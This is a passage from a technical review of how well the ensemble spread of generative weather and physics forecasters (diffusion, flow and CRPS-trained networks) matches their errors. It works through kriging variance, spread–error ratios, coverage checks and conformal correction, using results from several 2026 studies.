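Tolloso and colleagues fitted such a curve using lower-energy arrangements. It reduced the calibration error from 0.43 to 0.15 on new lower-energy arrangements. On higher-energy ones, where a reliable warning is most valuable because the cases are unfamiliar, it increased the error from 2.97 to 8.11, while the rank correlation hardly changed. The curve was flat beyond the largest variance in the data used to fit it, so it could not assign the larger uncertainties that the higher-energy cases needed.

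Rescaling can also fail on familiar cases if different groups need different corrections. The spread is three times too wide at the coastal station and three times too narrow at the mountain station. Over both stations together, the root-mean-square spread and the root-mean-square error are both 3.54 degrees, so the pooled spread–error ratio is exactly 1. A correction based on that ratio would change nothing, even though the mountain station's 95% intervals contain only 49% of outcomes. Correcting each station separately would solve the problem, but it requires past errors from each location, which are not available where there is no sensor.

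## Why should uncertainty grow with distance from observations?

Uncertainty should grow with distance from observations because values at nearby locations tend to be similar, so a sensor provides more information about its surroundings than about places far away. The growth should level off at the distance where a reading no longer helps. A spread that follows this pattern is plausible, but one could draw much the same pattern from a map of the sensors, without running a forecaster.

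### Kriging with one sensor

Kriging, a standard method for estimating values between measurements, includes a formula for the uncertainty of its estimates. Machine-learning researchers use a closely related method called Gaussian process regression. Both methods treat the unknown field as random and rely on the covariance between each pair of places, which measures how strongly the values at those two places vary together.

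The simplest version assumes that one already knows the field's average and all the covariances. The prediction at a new place is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant, and the weights are the ones that minimize the variance of the error. Marinescu (2024), in *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression*, derives that minimum:

error variance = σ*² − kᵀ(Σ + τ²I)⁻¹k

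Here σ*² is the variance of the field at the new place before any readings, k lists the covariances between the field there and at each sensor, Σ contains the covariances among the sensors, τ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is how much the readings reduce the variance. It is large when the field at the new place is strongly correlated with the field at the sensors, but a sensor that mostly duplicates its neighbours adds little to it.

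Suppose there is one noise-free sensor, the variance is the same everywhere, and places a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d/L). The constant L is then the distance at which the correlation has fallen to 37%. The formula becomes

standard deviation = σ* √(1 − exp(−2d/L))

The table gives this standard deviation as a share of σ*, its value without observations. The last column repeats the calculation for a smoother field, whose correlation is exp(−d²/2L²).

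| Distance from the sensor | Correlation exp(−d/L) | Smoother field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1L | 43% | 10% |
| 0.5L | 80% | 47% |
| 1L | 93% | 80% |
| 2L | 99% | 99% |

Uncertainty rises and then levels off in both cases, but in the rougher field most of the rise happens very close to the sensor. If most test points were more than 2L from a sensor, even a perfect forecaster's spread would hardly change with distance.

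Sensor noise leaves some uncertainty even at the sensor's own location. If the noise has a tenth of the field's variance, the standard deviation there is 30% of its value without observations. Ordinary kriging also changes the level that uncertainty reaches far from the sensor, because it estimates the field's mean from the same readings. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) describes the resulting variance as the simple kriging variance plus a penalty for estimating the mean. With a single noise-free sensor, ordinary kriging predicts the sensor's reading everywhere. Far away, the error is the difference between two unrelated field values, so its standard deviation levels off at 141% of σ*.

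Marinescu points out that the error variance depends on the covariances but not on the observed values. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees around their average, and the sensor is 0.5L away. If it reads 4 degrees above average, the prediction is 2.4 degrees above average. If it reads 12 degrees above, the prediction is 7.3 degrees above. The standard deviation of the error is 4.0 degrees in both cases. With fixed sensors and fixed covariances, kriging therefore produces the same uncertainty map every day. (The readings can still matter indirectly, because people usually have to estimate the covariances from them.)

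In real weather, uncertainty depends on the observed values as well as the distance to the nearest sensor. If one station reads 5°C and the next reads 20°C, a front probably lies between them, and the temperature halfway is very uncertain. If both read 12°C, the temperature halfway is much less uncertain, even though the stations haven't moved. A generative forecaster could learn this difference from examples, which is the main reason to hope that its spread reflects more than distance from observations.

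### How a network can learn the pattern without measuring distance

SOLID's network receives the readings and a mask of their locations, but no distances. Valencia and colleagues still found that the spread of its predictions rises with distance from the nearest observation. The one-sensor example shows how this can happen.

Let the field have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let r be the sensor reading, and let ρ be the correlation between the sensor and some target place. Given r, the value at the target has a mean of ρr and a variance of v = 1 − ρ². Training adds noise of variance n to the true value and asks the network to recover it. For normal distributions, the estimate with the smallest squared error is

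ρr + [v / (v + n)] · (noisy value − ρr)

With n = 1, the weight on the noisy value is 15% at a distance of 0.1L and 50% at 2L. Because sampling starts from random noise, the network removes most of the differences between samples near the sensor and keeps more of them farther away. After the last denoising step, an ideal network's samples have a standard deviation of √v, the same as in kriging. The network can learn these weights without a distance formula because the wrong weights would increase its training error.

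The model needs training examples at many distances from observations. In *GenDA*, Giral, Manzano Sevillano and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to reconstruct simulated winds among the buildings of a Bristol neighbourhood. Each training step uses a new random set of sensors, covering between 0.1% and 5% of the points, and one step in ten uses no readings. The same street corner is sometimes next to a sensor and sometimes far from one, and from the steps without readings the network learns how much the wind varies when no observations constrain it. If the layout never changed, each place would always be the same distance from the nearest sensor, and the network would have little basis for adjusting the spread of its predictions when a sensor moved or failed.

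GenDA also worked with sensor layouts that were not in its training data. Its error was 29% of the wind field's overall magnitude when sensors were scattered at random, and 35% when the same numbers of sensors were placed in tight clusters or along routes. The additional error was mainly far from the clusters and routes.

Other generative models are trained only on complete maps, without sensor readings. At each denoising step, the sampler measures the mismatch between the current estimate and the readings, then adjusts the whole map to reduce it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*, tested several such models on US weather stations. They explain that the adjustment reaches places between stations through relationships the network has learned. Places weakly related to every station receive little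 adjustment, so the samples should still differ there.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version that blocks this route, so that each station's reading directly changes only the grid cells around it. They measured how much each version reduced error relative to ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from a physical model and observations. With a thinned network of stations, blocking the route increased the reduction at input stations from 70% to 80%, but decreased it at held-out stations from 22% to 8%.

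### When the nearest sensor is a poor guide

Uncertainty at a place depends on the number and arrangement of nearby sensors as well as the distance to the nearest one. With noise-free sensors and a correlation of exp(−d/L) at distance d, a place 0.5L from one sensor keeps 80% of the standard deviation it would have without observations. Adding a second sensor at the same distance on the opposite side lowers this to 68%, and four sensors at that distance to the north, east, south and west lower it to 61%. Four sensors at the same spot, 0.5L away, would leave it at 80%. Because the distance to the nearest sensor misses these differences, Huang and colleagues group their test stations by the mean distance to the five nearest input stations. This is better than using only the nearest station, but it still doesn't distinguish five stations in one town from five spread around the test site at the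 same mean distance.

Moving air or water also carries information in a particular direction. Saito and Kotsuki (2026) studied this in *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering*, using the Lorenz-96 model, a simple chaotic system of 40 points on a circle in which errors travel one way round. Half of the points were "land", each with a sensor, and half were "ocean", with only five randomly placed sensors in the cycle that produced the forecasts. Both shores of the ocean were next to land sensors, but the spread was smaller on the upstream side, which receives well-observed conditions from the land, than on the downstream side.

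Saito and Kotsuki then compared ways to place extra ocean sensors. Two-day forecast errors fell less when they chose sites mainly by how uncertain the current state was than when they chose sites by their expected effect on the forecast. The best site for a new sensor is therefore not necessarily one with a wide spread today.

In mountains, a valley station may be close to a summit on the map but have very different weather. In *Observation Assimilation Transformer Probabilistic Weather Analysis from Sparse Station Observations*, Donner, Cattaneo and colleagues (2026) therefore give their model, OAT, the height difference between places as well as the horizontal offset. OAT combines a weather model's output, terrain data and station readings into a probability distribution for the temperature or precipitation at any location. Its CRPS still rose with elevation for both variables, especially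 steeply for precipitation above 2 km in Switzerland.

Some places are hard to predict even close to a sensor. GenDA's remaining errors were mostly along the edges of buildings' wakes and in thin layers where the wind speed changes abruptly. Extra sensors bring limited gains in such a field. When Giral and colleagues increased the number of measurement points from 50 to 1,000, the CRPS at held-out points fell by only 31%, from 0.058 to 0.040, although with random placement the typical distance to the nearest measurement point would be about 4.5 times shorter.

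*Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-Matching* (Chakraborty and Maulik, 2026) gives evidence that the spread can reflect such local difficulty. Its model, a close relative of a diffusion model, generates eight-day sequences of global weather maps. In one test, the model was given values at every eighth grid point in each direction, on every fourth map. The spread was lowest around the observed points and highest over regions with active weather, where the errors were also concentrated. Distance to the nearest observation can't explain this difference between regions, because it repeats the same small pattern across the whole grid.

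The length L also varies between variables. In Huang and colleagues' tests, wind readings were useful at greater distances than temperature readings. At 80 to 100 km, the generative models still improved on ERA5's wind by more than 24%, but on its temperature by less than 15%. L can also change from day to day. In one snapshot of the Rocky Mountains, ERA5 was too cold at 91% of the held-out stations, by 6.5 degrees on average. Because the error was nearly uniform across the region, distant stations could help to correct it, and the models removed more than half of the error.

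### Error and spread at real stations

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how error changes with distance. They used 11,849 US stations and 360 hours spread over 2023, and held out 15% of the stations for testing. The table shows how much lower the root-mean-square error was than ERA5's, averaged over temperature, humidity and two wind components. It includes 3D-Var, a classical method that adjusts ERA5 to fit the stations.

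| Network and mean distance to the five nearest inputs | Generative models | 3D-Var |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, under 10 km | about 40% | about 40% |
| Full network, 50–60 km | about 25% | about 17% |
| Thinned to 1,000 stations, 100–160 km | 16–18% | 3–5% |

Measuring the improvement over ERA5 partly accounts for differences between places, since ERA5 is also likely to be less accurate at stations in difficult terrain. Distance still had a large effect.

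In the thinned network, the generative models' estimates of temperature and humidity were worse than ERA5's beyond about 150 km from observations. These models receive no ERA5 map for the hour being estimated, so without nearby readings they produce plausible US weather rather than that hour's weather. 3D-Var returns ERA5 far from any station. The level at which uncertainty stops growing therefore depends on what the model receives besides nearby observations.

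OAT receives a weather model's output everywhere, which limits how much its uncertainty can grow with distance from observations. Donner and colleagues tested it at 710 held-out European stations over a year. Its average CRPS for temperature was 0.714, against 0.903 for a version without station readings. If remote stations were as difficult as the average one, OAT's score far from other stations should level off near the score of that version, about 26% above OAT's average. The observed rise with distance was slight, as expected given this limit.

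For precipitation, the CRPS stayed fairly stable up to about 100 km and then rose noticeably. Donner and colleagues suggest that a station may stop being informative beyond 100 km. But the kriging formula predicts the opposite order, with the CRPS rising as the readings become less informative and flattening once they provide no information.

Differences between places may explain the late rise. Germany has a much denser network than most of the map, so the remote stations are largely in other countries, with different rainfall and terrain. Plotting the version without station readings in the same distance groups would test this. If its score also rose beyond 100 km, the remote stations would be harder to forecast. Donner and colleagues leave that version out of the distance chart because it doesn't use observations, but it would be a useful control for the same reason.

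These two studies measure error. OAT's CRPS also depends on its spread, but it doesn't show how the spread changes. Chakraborty and Maulik gave their model readings from weather balloons, with about 300 active launch sites at a typical time step, and measured spread by mapping the standard deviation of the model's samples. The spread was lower near the stations and higher over regions with few of them.

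The evidence is a map, with no plot of spread against distance. With eight ensemble members, the spread at a single point fluctuates by about 27% by chance, so the map's broad pattern is more reliable than its details. Most balloon sites are on land, so the map doesn't separate the effect of distance from the difference between land and ocean.

There is evidence from real stations that both errors and spread grow with distance from observations, but the evidence for errors and the evidence for spread come from different models in different regions. Showing that spread grows by the right amount would require measuring both in the same model at the same held-out stations.

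### Comparing the spread with a distance map

Even a close match between spread and error could come entirely from distance. Suppose half the places in a test are near sensors and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other half are far away and have errors with a standard deviation of 1.0. The model can tell only which half a place belongs to, and it issues the correct spread for each half. The formula for a perfect forecaster then applies, with

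q = 0.6² / 0.52 = 0.692

r² = 0.637 × (1 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.637 × 0.692) = 0.35

so the correlation between spread and absolute error is 0.59. Within either half, though, the spread is the same everywhere, so it gives no clue about which places will have larger errors.

Now suppose the weather matters as well. The standard deviation of the errors near sensors is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.3 in active ones, and far from sensors it is 0.5 or 1.5. All four combinations are equally common. An ideal forecaster issues the correct spread in each case, while a distance-only forecaster issues one spread for near places and another, five times as wide, for far ones. The correlations between spread and absolute error are:

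| Forecaster | All places | Near sensors only | Far from sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The two forecasters have fairly similar pooled correlations, although only one can distinguish calm weather from active weather. Correlations within distance bands show the difference clearly.

The bands have to be narrow. In the one-sensor example, uncertainty climbs from zero to 80% of its unobserved value within the first 0.5L, so a band covering that whole stretch would still contain most of the effect of distance. To see how much of a pooled correlation comes from distance, one can shuffle the spreads among the places in each band and recalculate the correlation. Shuffling would lower it from 0.66 to 0.37 for the ideal forecaster and leave it unchanged for the distance-only forecaster.

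We can also follow one held-out station through time. If the sensors don't move, its distance from them is constant, so any correlation between predicted uncertainty and error must come from something else, such as the weather or the season. Kriging with fixed covariances would show no correlation, because its uncertainty at the station never changes. In real networks, the distance can change when readings are missing. About 18% of the hourly station readings were missing in Huang and colleagues' data, so they recalculated the distances for each snapshot from the stations that were working.

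A direct comparison of the scores would take four steps:

1. Withhold some sensors, run the model with the others, and record the spread and the error of the ensemble mean at each withheld sensor.
2. On a separate set of cases, fit a curve that predicts the typical size of the error from distance alone.
3. On that same set, rescale the model's spread so that its overall size is right.
4. On new cases, centre two normal forecasts on the same ensemble mean, one with the model's rescaled spread and one with the spread from the distance curve, and compare their average CRPS.

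Both forecasts have the same centre and shape, so any difference in their scores comes from the spread. If the model's spread scores no better than the distance-based spread, a distance map would have worked just as well. A more demanding baseline could also use elevation, season and wind direction. Hopson and colleagues used similar logic in their rainfall test, with the forecast amount in place of distance.

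The difference in CRPS may be small even when the model's spread is much more informative, as in the town with settled and unsettled days. The test therefore needs many cases, and reporting the correlations within bands alongside the scores helps.

### Places without a held-out sensor

With real data, researchers can measure the error only at held-out sensors. They usually choose these sensors at random from an existing network, so most are where the network is dense. US stations, for example, cluster in populated areas such as New England and California. Huang and colleagues warn that a simple average over stations gives these clusters too much weight, which is one reason they report results by distance.

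The most remote places have no stations at all. In one of Huang and colleagues' snapshots of the Great Lakes, ERA5's westerly wind was too strong at all 64 held-out stations, by 4.5 metres per second on average. The generative models roughly halved the error at those stations, which are on the shore, and extended a smooth correction over the open water. Huang and colleagues caution that nobody can verify this correction over the lakes' interiors, which have no observations. For the same reason, nobody could check whether a wide spread over the water was right.

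Removing input stations can imitate a large gap in observations. Thinning the US network to 1,000 stations raised the mean distance from a typical location to its five nearest input stations from 48 to 142 km. This test revealed the poor temperature and humidity estimates far from stations. But it had only 150 held-out stations, all in places where someone had chosen to put a station. An error curve from such sites may not apply to a lake or a remote summit.

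Leaving a region out of training doesn't test the effect of distance from observations if the model still receives observations from that region as inputs. Donner and colleagues excluded Switzerland and its surroundings from OAT's training data, but supplied 372 of the region's 466 stations as inputs and tested the model on the other 94. The result shows how well OAT works in unfamiliar terrain with a good station network nearby. To test remoteness, they would have needed to withhold all inputs within some distance of each test station.

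Some researchers instead use a reanalysis such as ERA5 as the truth, because it has a value everywhere. Chakraborty and Maulik calculate most of their errors against ERA5, but they also withheld 20% of the stations for a separate check. At the withheld surface stations, their model's temperature error was 3.24 degrees and ERA5's, on the same coarse grid, was 3.06 degrees, so ERA5 was nearly as far from the measurements as the model was.

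A model trained on ERA5 can also reproduce ERA5's errors, which are likely to persist where there are few observations to correct them. In the Rocky Mountain snapshot, a model that matched ERA5 exactly would still have a root-mean-square error of 8.1 degrees against the stations.

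## Is the spread of current generative forecasters the right size?

The spread is usually too small. In most tests published in 2026, diffusion models and closely related models had a spread well below their error, sometimes less than half of it. Networks trained directly on the CRPS tend to have a spread closer to their error, although it is often still too small for rain and in long forecasts. Some forecasters have too large a spread, and others only appear to because the reference data contain errors.

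Unlike the correlation between spread and error, the spread–error ratio, interval coverage and rank histograms all respond to the size of the spread.

### The spread–error ratio

For an ensemble of M members with mean m and spread s, and an observed value y, the ratio is

ratio = √[(M + 1)/M] · √(average of s²) / √(average of (m − y)²)

Fortin and colleagues explained the details of this formula in *Why Should Ensemble Spread Match the RMSE of the Ensemble Mean?* (2014). The formula averages the variances and then takes the square root. Averaging the spreads instead would give the ideal forecaster in the town with settled and unsettled days an average of 2 degrees against an error of 2.24, a ratio of 0.89, even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts. The factor (M + 1)/M allows for the chance error in the mean of a small ensemble. Without it, a perfect ensemble has a ratio of 0.95 with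 ten members and 0.82 with two.

A ratio of 1 can also hide spreads that are too wide in some cases and too narrow in others, as it did for the coastal and mountain stations. The same happens in the town if a forecaster confuses settled and unsettled days, issuing a spread of 3 degrees on settled days and 1 degree on unsettled ones. The root-mean-square spread is still 2.24 degrees, equal to the root-mean-square error, so the ratio is 1.

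### Coverage and rank histograms

The backwards forecaster fails a check of interval coverage. Its 90% intervals contain the observation on practically all settled days but only 42% of unsettled days, or 71% overall. Its 50% intervals contain it on 96% of settled days and 18% of unsettled days, or 57% overall. Coverage is too low at the 90% level and too high at the 50% level, so a test needs several levels.

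A rank histogram, which counts the members below each observation, is flat for a perfect ensemble. An ensemble that is too narrow produces a U shape, because too many observations fall outside all the members. An ensemble that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a constant bias produces a slope. The backwards forecaster would produce a hump and two raised ends. A U shape can have other causes, such as forecasts that are too high in some places and too low in others. The same shapes appear in the probability integral transform histogram, the histogram of predicted probabilities that Gneiting and colleagues used.

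A coverage check can make a small ensemble seem overconfident even when nothing is wrong with it. With a perfect ensemble of M members, the observation is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions among them, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(M + 1). The full range of ten members therefore contains only 9/11, or 82%, of outcomes. Most software finds the ends of a 90% interval by interpolating between members, which puts the interval inside that range. For a normal distribution, such an interval contains about 76% of outcomes.

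### Diffusion and flow models

HRRRCast, an experimental diffusion model from the US weather agency NOAA, was trained on nine years of analyses from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a physical model that covers the United States on a 3 km grid. *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared its three-hour rainfall forecasts with those of HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physical models. From late July to early October 2026, HRRRCast had a 9% lower root-mean-square error and a better CRPS than HREF. But its spread was far smaller than its error, while HREF's spread was larger than its own error at every lead time.

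The ratio gave little idea of how well either ensemble predicted particular amounts of rain. For light rain, HREF's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies and HRRRCast's were often too high. For more than 25.4 mm in three hours, HRRRCast's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than HREF's. When HREF gave its highest probabilities of rain that heavy, it fell only about 16% of the time, compared with 39% for HRRRCast.

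Flow models are relatives of diffusion models that learn to turn random noise into a plausible outcome along a smooth path. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to predict radar images of storms up to 100 minutes ahead. The spread of its 16 members grew steadily with lead time, as it should, but the spread–error ratio stayed at about 0.43 at all lead times. If the errors were normally distributed, a ratio that low would put about 45% of observations outside the range of the members, compared with 12% for a perfect ensemble. The paper's rank histogram was U-shaped and higher on the right, meaning that observations fell above every member more often than below every member.

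Larger ensembles, which Nagashima and colleagues suggest might help, would raise a ratio of 0.43 to only about 0.44, because adding members would remove only the chance error in the ensemble mean.

Diffusion models that add detail to coarse climate maps have a similar problem. Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, sharpened global maps from a resolution of about 300 km to 28 km. They trained one model with the coarse maps as input and another on detailed maps alone, then steered the second model's output towards the coarse map during sampling. When the coarse maps came from ERA5, both models had ratios of 0.56 to 0.70 for temperature and wind, and the ratios for precipitation were 0.24 and 0.30.

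With coarse maps from LUCIE, a fast neural network that imitates a climate model, the ratios of spread to error ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. At 0.11, the 90% intervals would contain only 14% of outcomes if the errors were normally distributed. Part of this shortfall comes from LUCIE's bias, because rerunning the sharpening step with fresh noise produces a spread that doesn't reflect errors every member inherits from the same coarse map.

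The two sets of ratios are hard to compare, however. For north–south wind, the CRPS of the model trained with coarse maps fell from 1.55 to 0.47 when LUCIE's maps replaced the more accurate ERA5 maps. The two tests therefore probably scored different quantities, perhaps weather at single times in one and long-term averages in the other.

Guan and colleagues say that strong steering narrows the ensemble by pulling every member towards the same coarse map. They did not test different steering strengths. Their results also suggest this explanation is incomplete, because the steered model followed its coarse input only weakly.

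Steering had caused problems in earlier work. In 2024, Manshausen and colleagues steered a diffusion model with weather-station readings to map wind and rain over the central United States, and listed insufficient spread among its remaining flaws. Turan, Liu and Xiao (2026), in *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations*, show that the method of steering matters a lot. They trained one diffusion model on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, and used it to reconstruct trajectories from occasional noisy readings.

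An existing sampler, DAPS, produced ensembles that were far too wide and seemed unaffected by the readings. Turan and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that errors in different variables and at different times are unrelated. Their replacement uses 200 samples to estimate how these errors are related. Its trajectories followed the truth much more closely, but the ensemble was too narrow, especially when the simulated sensor returned a signed square of the true value. The same trained network thus gave ensembles that were too wide or too narrow, depending on the sampler. For turbulent convection, they report that the reconstructed fields have realistic large-scale statistics, but this does not show that the ensemble has the right spread.

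### Networks trained on the CRPS

Lang and colleagues trained ECMWF's 2024 network on an almost fair CRPS, an early use of a method that other weather groups have since adopted. Alet and colleagues used this method in 2025. Carpenter and colleagues followed that design to test whether HRRRCast's narrow spread was related to diffusion, training a separate network that produces each member in a single pass from the weather inputs and 32 random numbers.

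In ensembles of ten, the CRPS-trained network's spread–error ratio was closer to 1 than the diffusion model's for most variables and lead times. The diffusion model's spread was systematically too narrow. For hourly rain and radar reflectivity, which matter most in storms, both models' spread was too narrow. Carpenter and colleagues still see reasons to use the diffusion model, because it produces sharper and more coherent storms.

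Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*. They simulated four physical systems on a 64×64 grid and trained a CRPS network and a flow model on each, both with about 80 million parameters and the same computing budget. They also trained a network on squared error and created its ensemble by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during each run. The table gives the spread–error ratio for predictions of the next four time steps. The figures in brackets are the average gap between nominal and actual coverage, over levels from 5% to 95%.

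| System | Trained on CRPS | Flow model | Squared error with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.31 (0.02) | 1.05 (0.07) |
| Rising smoke | 1.16 (0.12) | 0.65 (0.28) | 0.68 (0.19) |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.67 (0.20) | 0.57 (0.18) | 0.93 (0.06) |
| Quantum fluid | 0.92 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.24) | 0.98 (0.04) |

The CRPS-trained network's ratio was closer to 1 than the flow model's on all four systems. Its coverage was much better for the smoke and the quantum fluid, and slightly worse for the other two.

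A ratio close to 1 doesn't necessarily mean a good forecast, as the dropout network shows. Its ratio was the closest to 1 on three of the four systems, but its CRPS was the worst on all four, 1.6 to 30 times that of the CRPS-trained network. Its training didn't adjust the spread to match the errors, and its dropout rate of 10% came from earlier work on weather, so its good ratios may be partly luck.

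These simulations are deterministic, and a perfect forecaster would have almost no spread, so the spread has to represent the network's own errors. A network can learn how large its errors typically are on the training simulations, but its errors on new simulations may be larger.

The gap between the CRPS-trained and flow models widened in most of the longer forecasts, in which each model fed its predictions back into itself for 100 steps. For the smoke, the CRPS-trained network's 90% intervals contained 73% of true values at the first step and 37% at the last, while the flow model's coverage fell from 60% to 19%. Greenbury and colleagues used ten members, and a perfect ensemble of that size would be expected to cover 76%. The small ensemble therefore accounts for most of the CRPS-trained network's initial shortfall from 90%, but not for the later decline. For the swirling fluid, the CRPS-trained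 network's coverage averaged 87% over the 100 steps. Its spread was probably too wide, even though 87% is slightly below 90%, because even the full range of ten perfect members would contain fewer of the true values.

With interpolated intervals, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of ten members would have an average coverage gap of about 0.09, so the smallest gap in the table doesn't necessarily indicate the best calibration.

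Greenbury and colleagues also chose the final network differently for the two methods. They kept the last version of each flow model. In some CRPS runs, coverage got worse while the validation loss kept improving, so for the CRPS models they kept the version with the best interval score, which rewards narrow intervals but penalizes those that miss the true value. Choosing by CRPS loss instead gave similar coverage on most systems but worse coverage for the quantum fluid, so the selection may account for part of the difference between the methods on that system.

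### Why the training objective could matter

Training on the CRPS directly penalizes a wrong spread. The network produces several members for the same case, and the loss is lowest on average when the members are as far from each other as they are from the outcome. But the penalty is small. A normal forecast with half the correct spread has an expected CRPS only 8% above the best possible.

Diffusion and flow models learn to remove noise from one training example at a time, and their training never compares ensemble members with one another. The spread emerges only when a sampler applies the network repeatedly, and this step can make the spread too small even if the network is perfectly trained.

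The loss used by Nagashima and colleagues shows how. Their partly noisy states are mixtures, (1 − t) × outcome + t × noise, and the network learns to jump from noise level t to a lower level r. Because training minimizes squared error, the best network returns the average of all the states at level r that are compatible with the present one. Averages vary less than the states themselves. If the outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation 1, a jump multiplies each sample's distance from the mean by

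[(1 − t)(1 − r)σ² + tr] / [(1 − t)²σ² + t²]

A single jump from pure noise (t = 1) to the outcome (r = 0) multiplies it by zero, so every member lands on the mean. With two equal jumps and σ = 1, the factors are ½ and 1, which leaves half the correct spread. The same formula describes the sampler in Greenbury and colleagues' flow model, which takes 50 short straight steps. Multiplying the factors for equal steps gives the share of the correct spread that remains:

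| σ, relative to the noise | 4 steps | 8 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 72% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 7% | 43% |

The sampler needs more steps when the outcome is more predictable. The rain model uses four steps, so its ratio of 0.43 may be largely due to the sampler. The formula can't settle this because rain is far from normally distributed. Measuring the ratio again with eight or sixteen steps would be an easy test.

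Greenbury and colleagues varied the number of steps in their flow model, and more steps typically improved coverage but hardly changed accuracy. However, the model's spread was too wide for the swirling fluid, which it predicted with an error of only about 0.02% of the field's normal variation. The formula would suggest that the spread should be far too narrow when the fluid is this predictable, so an imperfect network can evidently widen the spread as well as narrow it.

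Data compression also affects spread. The flow model in the main comparison worked on a compressed version of each field. When Greenbury and colleagues trained it on the full fields, its coverage improved substantially, to roughly that of the CRPS-trained network. For the smoke, raising the compression from 6 to 24 times made the flow model's coverage worse. A CRPS network trained on compressed fields lost little coverage on three systems, but its ensemble collapsed on the quantum fluid. So the flow model's narrow spread in the main comparison came largely from compression. Compression can't explain the narrow spread in HRRRCast, whose diffusion model works on the full 3 km grid.

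HRRRCast's loss could distort its probabilities in a different way. To improve forecasts of severe storms, it weights errors up to three times as heavily where rain or reflectivity is extreme. If a single pixel had a 10% chance of heavy rain, a diffusion model that minimized the weighted loss perfectly would produce heavy rain there in 3 × 0.1 / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 25%, of its samples. Carpenter and colleagues chose a maximum weight of three partly because a weight of five made the overall distribution of reflectivity less realistic.

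### Forecasts that are, or look, too wide

The spread of GenCast, a diffusion model, is about the right size. Price and colleagues found that its spread–error ratio was near 1 after the first two to three days of the forecast. Before that, the spread appeared too wide because they treated the reference analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather, as exact.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let the analysis have an error with standard deviation τ. The members start from slightly different states to represent this error, and by some later time the forecast has added an independent uncertainty g. The correct spread is then √(τ² + g²). But the ensemble is centred on an analysis at the start, and the check compares it with another analysis from the same system. If both share the same error, it cancels, and the measured error is only g. A perfect ensemble would have a ratio of

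√(τ² + g²) / g

which is 1.41 when g equals τ and 1.05 when g is three times τ. The ensemble looks much too wide at first, and the effect fades as the forecast uncertainty grows.

GenCast's result shows that a diffusion model's spread need not be too narrow. It doesn't isolate the effect of training, because GenCast's members start from different states, while HRRRCast's all start from the same one.

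Independent measurement errors have the opposite effect. If a thermometer's error has standard deviation τ and the true forecast uncertainty is σ, a perfect ensemble has a ratio of σ/√(σ² + τ²), or 0.89 when τ is half of σ. Adding random errors with standard deviation τ to the members before comparing them with the readings corrects for this. Measurement errors are unlikely to explain the rain model's ratio of 0.43, since they would have to be about twice as large as the true forecast uncertainty.

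They also can't explain why the temperature forecasts of Donner and colleagues' model, OAT, were too wide at Swiss stations. Measurement error would have made those forecasts look narrower relative to their errors, so the real excess width may be even larger. OAT's training data included no Swiss stations, so a model isn't always overconfident at locations outside its training data.

### Maps of spread and error

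Researchers often support their uncertainty estimates by showing a map of the spread next to a map of the error, as *Tyche* (2026) does with maps that match. Ayapilla and colleagues also compare their spread with that of an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method that combines many physical simulations with observations. Both spreads were widest in the most active parts of the flow.

Such maps add information about location that a single ratio lacks. If the town's settled and unsettled days were instead two neighbouring regions, a pair of maps would show the backwards forecaster's error, even though its overall ratio is 1. But the two maps can have the same pattern when the spread is ten times too small, and the difference is easy to miss if each map has its own colour scale. Maps averaged over time also show only which places are usually hard to predict, not whether the spread changes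 correctly from day to day, which the spread-reliability slope tests.

Greenbury and colleagues mapped the coverage of the 90% intervals at every grid point. Except for the swirling fluid, both models' intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, and increasingly so in later steps. A few bad regions therefore don't explain the models' low average coverage.

To correct the intervals, they ran about 100 new simulations of each system. For every grid point, variable and time step, they found how many times the spread an interval had to extend on each side to contain 90% of the errors. This method is called conformal prediction. The table shows the median widening it required:

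| System | Trained on CRPS | Flow model |
|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Rising smoke | 2.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Quantum fluid | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Reacting chemicals | 18 times | 8.4 times |

Intervals interpolated from only ten members are too narrow, so even a perfect, normally distributed ensemble of that size would need its intervals widened by a factor of about 1.4. The CRPS-trained network needed less widening than that for the swirling fluid, which again suggests that its spread was too wide. For the chemicals, it needed about twice as much widening as the flow model, even though its ratio had been closer to 1 over the first four steps.

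After the correction, the 90% intervals contained 90 to 92% of the true values for the smoke and the two fluids. For the chemicals, the CRPS-trained network's corrected intervals contained an average of 92% on a separate set of 48 simulations, but coverage varied widely with the pattern the chemicals formed. It was 69% for maze-like patterns and practically 100% for small moving spots called gliders. The exact figures for individual patterns are uncertain because each pattern had only eight simulations.

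## Can these checks show that a model knows when it is wrong?

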